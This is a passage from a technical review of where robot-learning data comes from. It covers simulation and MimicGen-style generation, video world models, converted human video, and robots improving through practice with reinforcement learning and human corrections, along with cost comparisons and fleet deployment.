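The small differences mean little because Sato and colleagues made only 15 attempts per policy and task. Simulation's apparent advantage for π0.5 is one extra success on each task. But only SmolVLA's row suggests that simulated data is worth less than about a tenth as much as real data. All these tasks involve mostly rigid objects, which favours simulation.

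The advantage of simulated data grew when conditions changed. When *Zero-HLM* moved the robot's starting point, the table and the objects, success was 69% with simulated data and 23% with real demonstrations. Only the simulated episodes had been expanded to include such changes. A person could have recorded the same variety, but only by repeatedly moving the robot and the furniture.

Success can also depend on choices that seem minor. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up, first by copying a demonstrator and then by reinforcement learning. The real robot succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. With a different vision network, SigLIP, the policy's success rate fell from 67% to 42% in simulation and to zero on the real robot. But *MolmoB0T* used SigLIP without a similar drop, so developers cannot assume that a result from one system will hold in another.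 GEN-1.5 can avoid this kind of training by using a single simulated attempt as its example, but only for some short tasks.

### When generating becomes cheaper

Preparing a simulation takes time before the first episode exists. If preparation takes $F$ minutes, each simulated demonstration $g$ minutes and each teleoperated one $h$ minutes, simulation becomes quicker after

$$n = \frac{F}{h-g}$$

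demonstrations. In the study by Sato and colleagues, preparation took 36 minutes for the block and 95 for the fruit, and the break-even points were 73 and 168 demonstrations. Nearly all the preparation was the planner's search for 50 initial solutions, which a MimicGen-style program then multiplied. Only about a third of the multiplied attempts passed the checks.

These break-even points count demonstrations, and a simulated demonstration was worth less than a teleoperated one. By the formula, each simulated demonstration saved about half a minute, so 100 teleoperated ones took roughly an hour. The 1,000 simulated ones probably took longer. The method mainly saves human effort, since a person only has to film the workspace, calibrate the cameras and write an instruction, whether the dataset contains 100 episodes or 1,000. A language model turns the instruction into a goal and a scoring rule,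 choosing from thirteen ready-made checks so that it cannot invent a faulty one. So far, the method works only for rigid objects on a table.

Making the images realistic with a generative model costs much more than ordinary rendering. *DemoFoundry* puts the average cost of each of $N$ demonstrations at

$$\frac{\$9}{N} + \$0.765,$$

where the $9 pays for programming the task. This is below its $2.42 for teleoperation from the sixth demonstration on. But $0.765 for 30 seconds is about $92 an hour, more than teleoperation probably costs in China, and the estimate excludes training the image model.

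### Video models that generate robot episodes

A video model can simulate a scene from a picture, without the model of every object that a physics simulator needs, because it has learned from recordings how scenes usually change. *DreamGen* (2025) tuned such a model on 2,884 episodes of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down. Given a first image and a written instruction, the model produces a video of the robot doing a task that was not in its robot data. Another model then estimates the robot's movements from the video, and the video and movements together serve as a demonstration.

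The researchers generated 50 episodes for each of 14 new behaviours and trained a policy on these alone. The success rate rose from 11.2% to 43.2%, although nobody had steered the robot through any of the behaviours. The video model had presumably learned them from videos of people. This success rate is too low for practical work, but a physics simulator could not have produced these episodes without someone building each scene.

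Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, built a video model that responds to movements instead of text. Given the current scene $s_t$ and a robot action $a_t$, it draws the next scene from

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The model learned from 44,711 hours of egocentric human video, most of which has no action data. A separate network therefore compresses the change between successive frames into 32 numbers, which can stand in for the missing data because they have room for little more than the movement. The researchers then replace these numbers with a particular robot's commands and train the model on a smaller set of that robot's recordings. A faster version produces about 11 frames a second and can run for over a minute.

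The main weakness of such models is physics. Objects may vanish, change shape or move before anything touches them. Twelve volunteers compared pairs of videos for such faults, and judged the physics of DreamDojo's larger version better than the original video model's in 73.5% of comparisons. The test did not measure how often the physics was right. Images also get worse over time because each new frame builds on generated ones, much as a policy's errors lead it into unfamiliar situations.

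Gao and colleagues point out that robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, so models trained on them often fail to respond to unusual commands. A model that has seen only successful grasps may generate video of a cup rising even when the gripper closes beside it. In a test with movements such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing, pretraining on human video lowered the pixel error by about 10%. The gain is modest, and a policy trained on the generated videos could still learn that a bad grasp works. Gao and colleagues propose their model mainly for testing policies, planning and practising teleoperation.

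*DreamFAR* (2026) used a similar model to collect demonstrations. An operator moved leader arms while watching a robot that existed only in generated video. Training on 75 such episodes and 75 real ones gave 63% success at putting bags of chips into a basket, nearly double the result from the real ones alone. But the combined set was twice as large, and each policy had only ten trials. The generated episodes needed no physical robot, but each still took an operator's time.

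### Turning existing recordings into robot data

Human video already shows real physics, so some developers keep the movement and replace the person with a robot. *Ego2Robot* (2026) converts egocentric video into complete episodes for a particular robot, with images of that robot and the actions it would need. The researchers recorded about seven minutes of a person playing with the objects in each scene, and added the converted episodes to 20 teleoperated demonstrations per task. They also used converted video in pretraining, which accounts for part of the gain. The two changes together raised results on all five tasks, by up to 14 points for putting blocks into a drawer and 13 for inserting a screw.

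VideoManip, from Carnegie Mellon University, is meant to work with any video that shows a person handling an object. According to *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* (Lindahl, 2026), the system reconstructs the hand and object in three dimensions, estimates where they touch, and translates the movement for a robot hand. A simulator then produces variations of the task. Lindahl reports that robots trained this way could do a variety of real tasks, but gives no success rates.

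These conversions tend to fail at contact, because the hand usually hides it from the camera. The main failures of *EgoEngine* (2026), a similar system, were unstable pinch grasps and fingers that closed at the wrong moment. Building a digital copy of each scene also remained a bottleneck. There is an enormous amount of internet video, but data quality may matter more than quantity. Pei cites a robot model, Liber-0, for which 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video.

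Developers can also convert recordings of one robot into recordings of another. Ji and colleagues erase the robot from each frame, fill in the background, and paste in a simulated robot of another type whose gripper follows the same path. They used nine types of robot to produce more than 4.4 million episodes. Training on these episodes improved policies' success by 24 to 45% on previously unseen combinations of arm and gripper. This makes teleoperated data less dependent on one robot, although the task, the room and the operator's method stay the same.

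Simulation and human video can also complement each other, because simulation provides exact actions for the robot's own body and the video shows real rooms and objects. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), policies trained on human video and 80 robot episodes succeeded in 45% of attempts in unfamiliar conditions. Adding simulated data in an earlier training stage raised this to 75%. Mixing all the data in a single stage gave only 55%, though the size of that difference is uncertain because each policy had only 20 attempts.

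### Costs, variety and remaining human work

| Source | Cost of one more hour | Easiest way to add variety | Physical accuracy | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About $55 to $160 | Take the robot to new places | Real, on the right robot | Perform every episode |
| Worn camera | About $9 | Recruit people in new places | Real, but with a different body and usually no force | Perform every episode |
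| Physics simulator with a planner | About $0.25 | Generate scenes and objects | Good for rigid objects, weak for cloth and fine contact | Build objects, program skills and scoring rules |
| MimicGen | Mostly computing | Move the objects | As for the simulator | Build the scene and record dozens of demonstrations per task |
| Video model | Computing, probably far more than ordinary rendering | Write a new instruction or supply a new image | Plausible, but with no guarantee | Record some robot data and check the results |
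| Converted human video | About $9 plus computing | Film new people and places | Real movement, estimated contact | Perform the task, and sometimes model the objects |

The data source with the lowest hourly cost in the table can still be a more expensive way to teach a particular task. A company that wants a robot to sort a thousand kinds of rigid parcel can spread the cost of a simulation over millions of episodes. But scanning one unusual garment, modelling its fabric and programming a fold could easily take longer than recording 50 demonstrations. Coding agents are lowering the setup cost, as *DemoFoundry*'s $9 per task shows, but they cannot correct a simulator that models fabric inaccurately.

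Simulation has weakened the case for teleoperating robots through thousands of hours of picking and placing, but it has been less useful for tasks that depend on cloth, force or close-fitting parts. *MolmoB0T* proposes that people concentrate on tasks that are hard to simulate or program. It adds that, to work reliably, a robot may still need data from the place where it is used, including its own failures and the times a person had to step in.

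## Data that robots generate by acting

A robot also produces recordings, called autonomous data, while it runs its own policy. The robot attempts a task, such as folding a shirt, while the system records what it senses and does. A person or a program then scores the result. If someone is watching, they can take over when a sleeve slips, and the system records the correction too. Engineers update the policy using the recordings and scores, and the robot repeats the process with the new policy.

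Each round covers situations the current policy gets into, which demonstrators rarely reach. It also records what happens after a poor action, and occasionally a better method than any operator used. People don't have to perform the task for every recording, but they still do much of the other work.

### Half a million grasps

Google showed early on that robots could generate their own training data with very little human help. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) describe seven robot arms that made 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, in about 800 robot hours over four months, with no human demonstrations of grasping. To score each attempt, the robot dropped whatever it was holding, and a program compared camera images to check whether an object had fallen. The drop also returned the object to the bin, so the arms could run unattended at night and on weekends.

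From these attempts, a network learned to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the score the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. For every recorded step, training moved the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward at that step, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes quick success worth more than slow success. A successful lift earned a reward of 1 at the end. The formula passes that reward back one step at a time, first to closing the gripper around an object and then to moving towards it. To choose an action, the robot scored 64 random candidates, sampled again around the best six, and picked from those.

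The final policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects it had not trained on, compared with 78% for an earlier Google method trained on 900,000 grasps. Training on the 580,000 older attempts alone gave a success rate of 87%. Adding just 28,000 attempts by the policy as it learned raised this to 96%, so 5% more data removed about two thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new attempts corrected the network where it had overestimated bad grasps. The robot also developed methods of its own, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

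### Why demonstrations took over

Grasping suits this approach unusually well because a clumsy attempt sometimes works. The arms started with a simple hand-written program rather than random movements, and it succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) explain that a network needs both good and bad attempts to learn the difference, so they let a learned policy collect data only once it succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

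A robot moving at random is very unlikely to complete a long task. If folding a shirt took ten steps and a random movement got each one right a tenth of the time, the robot would need about ten billion attempts for one success. A few dozen demonstrations can produce a policy that sometimes succeeds. RL can then improve that policy, although Ibarz and colleagues warn that too much random exploration at the start quickly destroys what it learned from the demonstrations.

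Someone also has to restore the scene after each attempt. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learning was harder without resets, and much harder when the robots worked from camera images. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trained a second policy to undo what the first had done, which reduced the number of manual resets in simulation. But no policy can undo damage such as a broken wine glass. Ibarz and colleagues report that in most experiments up to 2021, one person closely watched one robot, resetting the scene and stopping the robot when necessary.

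Practice wears out the hardware too. The walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet. People had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors on the walking robot in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Wear on a gripper's fingers lowered the success of one of Google's grasping policies by 5% after as few as 800 grasps.

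Demonstrations avoid most of these problems. An operator still has to reset the scene, but nearly every episode contains useful movements, and operators rarely hit the table with the arm. Most developers therefore now start by training robots to copy demonstrations and add practice later.

### Judging every second

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence took a VLA trained on demonstrations and let it practise making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). People marked each episode as a success or a failure. These tasks can take several minutes, so one mark per episode gives little indication of which movements were good.

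A second network fills in the detail. It looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates how long the robot still needs. Every step costs one point and a failure costs a large penalty, so for an attempt that is going well, the estimated value $V(o_t)$ is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps compares the progress made with the time spent:

$$A_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

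Amin and colleagues calculate the advantage over 50 steps, or one second. For example, the network might predict that folding a shirt will take another 3,000 steps. If it predicts 2,900 a second later, the robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, and the advantage is $-50 - 2{,}900 + 3{,}000 = 50$. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250. Luck affects the advantage in any single second, but matters less over hundreds of episodes.

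A program then labels each moment "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and adds the label to the policy's prompt. The policy trains on both kinds of moments, and the robot later runs with the label set to "positive". The labels work like π0.7's quality scores, except that a good grasp can be labeled "positive" even if the fold ends badly.

The threshold determines how selective the training is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts they lowered the share to about 10%, because the policy was already reliable but slow and they wanted it to learn only from the fastest stretches.

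The training combines three kinds of data:

- Demonstrations come first. Both networks pretrain on tens of thousands of hours of them, and the policy then trains on demonstrations of the particular task, all labelled positive.
- Autonomous attempts show the policy's own habits, and the value network's estimates determine the labels.
- Corrections come from experts who take over during some attempts. They always count as positive, on the assumption that the expert acts well.

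After each round, the engineers retrain both networks on all the data for the task. They start from the pretrained versions because repeatedly updating the latest versions could make them drift.

Amin and colleagues say that corrections alone would not be enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct it with varying quality, and corrections do little to make it faster. They found the robot hard to correct at all once it folded T-shirts almost as fast as its demonstrators.

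### What practice added

The gains below are relative to the same model after pretraining and task demonstrations, but before practice.

| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
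| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |

Final success rates were above 90% except on the varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round before it doubled.

The T-shirt result is the best evidence that practice itself helps, because no expert corrections contributed to it. On the other tasks, some of the gain could have come from the experts' corrections. None of the comparisons gave the policy an equal amount of extra demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether an hour of practice improves the policy more than an hour of teleoperation.

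How the policy uses the data matters. Amin and colleagues tried two other training methods on the same T-shirt recordings. One gave less weight to poor actions instead of labelling them, and the resulting policy folded fairly reliably but much more slowly. The other, a standard RL method called PPO, was stable only with very small updates and struggled to improve on the starting policy.

Practice can also remove a specific mistake. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up, and the starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this took no corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so human corrections may have contributed to the result.

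Physical Intelligence later reused recordings from such specialist policies to train π0.7.

### The last few millimetres

Retraining a whole VLA after every few hundred attempts is slow. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at the company present a quicker method for tasks such as plugging in a cable, where most of the task is easy but success depends on a few seconds. The method leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks beside it while the robot practises. The large model compresses the information from its inputs into a short list of numbers, the "RL token", which the small networks use as input.

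The large model proposes a chunk of ten actions, $\tilde a$, covering a fifth of a second. One small network edits the proposal into $a$, and the other estimates $Q(x,a)$, the score that the edited chunk will lead to in situation $x$. Training the editor minimises

$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2.$$

The first term favours actions with a high expected score. The second keeps the robot's actions close to those the large model would have chosen, so the robot searches among sensible movements. This second term mattered most among the parts that Xu and colleagues removed in tests.

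Choosing ten actions at a time also matters. The difficult part of a task lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, and the only reward comes at the end. When each decision covers ten steps, that reward has to pass back through only 25 to 100 decisions. Two rival methods that chose one action at a time failed to learn to insert an Ethernet plug.

Each task used 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, followed by 400 to 1,000 practice episodes that yielded between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. On the hardest part of driving in a small screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. The policy for plugging in an Ethernet cable was already reliable, but practice made it much faster, and half of its insertions were quicker than every human demonstration. The original policy tended to approach the port, back off and try again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug in with one smooth movement. If the plug caught, the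 robot kept pressing and wiggled it, which it had not seen in any demonstration.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained the large model to copy a mixture of the demonstrations and the corrections, without RL. Its success rate on the Ethernet task was similar, but it gained much less speed because it was copying people. This fits the experience with π\*0.6. Corrections can make a robot more reliable, but it has to practise the task itself to become faster than the people who taught it.

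### Correcting instead of demonstrating again

Many robots mainly need to become more reliable, and corrections can help with that much more than the same effort spent on further demonstrations. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, using a leader arm that costs about $1,000. While the policy runs, the leader arm moves along with the robot, so the operator's hand is already in the right place when they take over. The operator can also scale the movement so the robot moves half as far as the hand during precise work.

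Yan and colleagues trained a policy on 25 demonstrations, then added either 25 more demonstrations or 25 short corrections.

| Task | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 25 demonstrations and 25 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| Putting a disc on a peg | 54% | 60% | 86% |

The extra demonstrations of cube sorting took 1,233 seconds to record, and the corrections took 253 seconds. The corrections averaged about ten seconds each, so their total probably excludes the time the operator spent watching the robot and waiting for it to fail. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, which is enough to show a benefit on both tasks but not to measure it precisely. In simulation, the advantage of corrections was smaller, at 8 and 10 percentage points.

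The corrections helped partly because people had guessed wrong about where the policy would fail. The robot was already good at putting the disc on the peg, even with only 2 millimetres of clearance. It mostly failed at picking up the disc, which slipped out unless the gripper held it below its widest point. In further full demonstrations, half the time would have gone to a step that the robot had nearly mastered.

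A correction is harder to perform than a demonstration in that the operator gets only one attempt. A demonstrator who drops the disc can delete the episode and start again, but nobody can recreate the exact situation in which a policy failed. The finer control was important because, at the normal scale, operators put the disc on the peg only about 40% of the time.

### Learning from failures without copying them

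Newer systems also use failed attempts for purposes other than choosing actions. Bi and colleagues' *Motus2* is a single model that proposes movements, predicts the camera images that would follow, and estimates how much progress those images show toward completing the task. It learns which movements to make only from successful recordings. Failures train the other two functions, because a recording of a dropped cup still shows how cups fall. The robot can then compare several movements before making one, and the same estimates can improve the policy without new physical attempts, to the extent that the predicted images are accurate.

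Nie and colleagues go further and leave all the model weights unchanged. In their system, GPT-6 Astra directs the robot through a set of tools and keeps a written record of each failure, its likely cause and what fixed it. The system consults this record when a similar situation comes up, and a person can read and edit it. The system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Nie and colleagues still start with a few demonstrations, because the robot was less reliable without them and experimenting on real hardware can be dangerous.

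### People beside the robot

As robots took on harder tasks, their practice needed more human work. A program could tell whether a gripper had picked something up, but it is much harder to check by program whether a shirt is neatly folded. Google faced this problem when it had robots sort rubbish at office waste stations. In *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023), people looked at images from every episode and marked whether the robot had sorted an object correctly.

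| System | Starting point | Scoring | Resets | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QT-Opt* | A simple program | A program | The robot drops the object, and people swap the objects every four hours by day | None |
| *Deep RL at Scale* | Programs and simulation | People, for every episode | People reshuffle the waste several times a day | None |
| *π\*0.6* | Demonstrations | People, for every episode | People | Experts take over in some attempts |
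| *RL Token* | Demonstrations | An operator, for every episode | Back to just before the difficult part | An operator takes over when needed, and also decides when practice begins |

Having a person attend the robot is expensive. In the Ethernet experiment, the first five minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect. At that rate, an hour of data would take roughly eight hours of someone's time. That comes to about $380 at the American costs assumed earlier for teleoperation, compared with $160 for a usable hour of demonstrations. But a task needs only a few hours of this data, which covers the seconds where the robot most needs to improve.

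Models could take over some of this work. Xu and colleagues already train the large model to decide when to hand over to the small one, and they suggest using models to score attempts. But GPT-5 missed about a third of the successes in the test described earlier, and counting failures as successes is more dangerous in RL. If a scorer passes shirts with hidden creases, the policy will tend to produce more of them as it practises, because they earn the same reward as well-folded shirts and are easier to produce.

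### Learning on the job

Goldberg and others hope that robots in paid use will supply their own training data. Google's waste robots were an early test of the idea, although nobody was paying for them. Twenty robots in a practice room recorded 540,000 episodes in four months, while 23 robots in three office buildings recorded 32,500 in 14 months. The practice room produced nearly 60 times as many episodes per month because robots there could work continuously. The office robots had to wait for people to throw things away, and the pandemic kept many people at home.

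The offices did supply variety. The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by about half while the buildings were quiet, and by 39% when more people returned and the robots encountered overflowing bins, tightly packed objects and packaging too large to grip. The practice room had prepared the robots less well for such scenes, so recordings of these scenes are especially valuable. Herzog and colleagues recreated some of them in the practice room, where robots could repeat them all day.

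*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes more recent reports from two of the company's partners, both of which charge for the work their robots do. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote staff stepping in when necessary. Including Weave's data in pretraining halved the number of interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and its data increased the number of items packed per hour.

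In these reports, companies describe their own products and don't say how much of the data came from robots working alone. The results do show that recordings from a job can improve performance at that job, but neither report includes a test of whether data from folding clothes in a laundromat helps a robot do anything else.

A large fleet would collect data quickly. If each robot worked 40 hours a week, 250 of them would match the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist AI was adding in 2025. Ultra says it is working towards hundreds of deployments. Fleets also become more important as robots improve, because failures become rarer and take longer to collect. A robot that folds a box in 12 seconds and fails once in a thousand attempts would need about 3,300 hours to fail a thousand times. That is about a year and a half of 40-hour weeks for one robot, but less than two eight-hour days for a fleet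 of 250.

The first few hundred robots are hard to get into use because customers won't pay for machines that don't work. Remote help reduces this problem. If people can fix a robot's mistakes remotely and cheaply, a company can sell the robot's work before the robot is fully reliable. Ultra reports one full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in eight hours. The customer gets packed orders whether the robot works alone or a person controls it, and each intervention can be used as a correction when training the next model.

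Warehouses and laundromats meet that condition better than homes. A remote worker can fix a badly folded shirt later but can't respond in time to save a glass knocked off a kitchen counter. Many people also would not want a stranger looking through a camera in their bedroom. Weave is developing robots for homes but has put its earlier versions in businesses. Figure's humanoid, which failed at 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, would need far more help than a packing robot. Until household robots improve, most data from paid work will come from a few repetitive jobs, and developers will have to get examples of cooking and tidying elsewhere.
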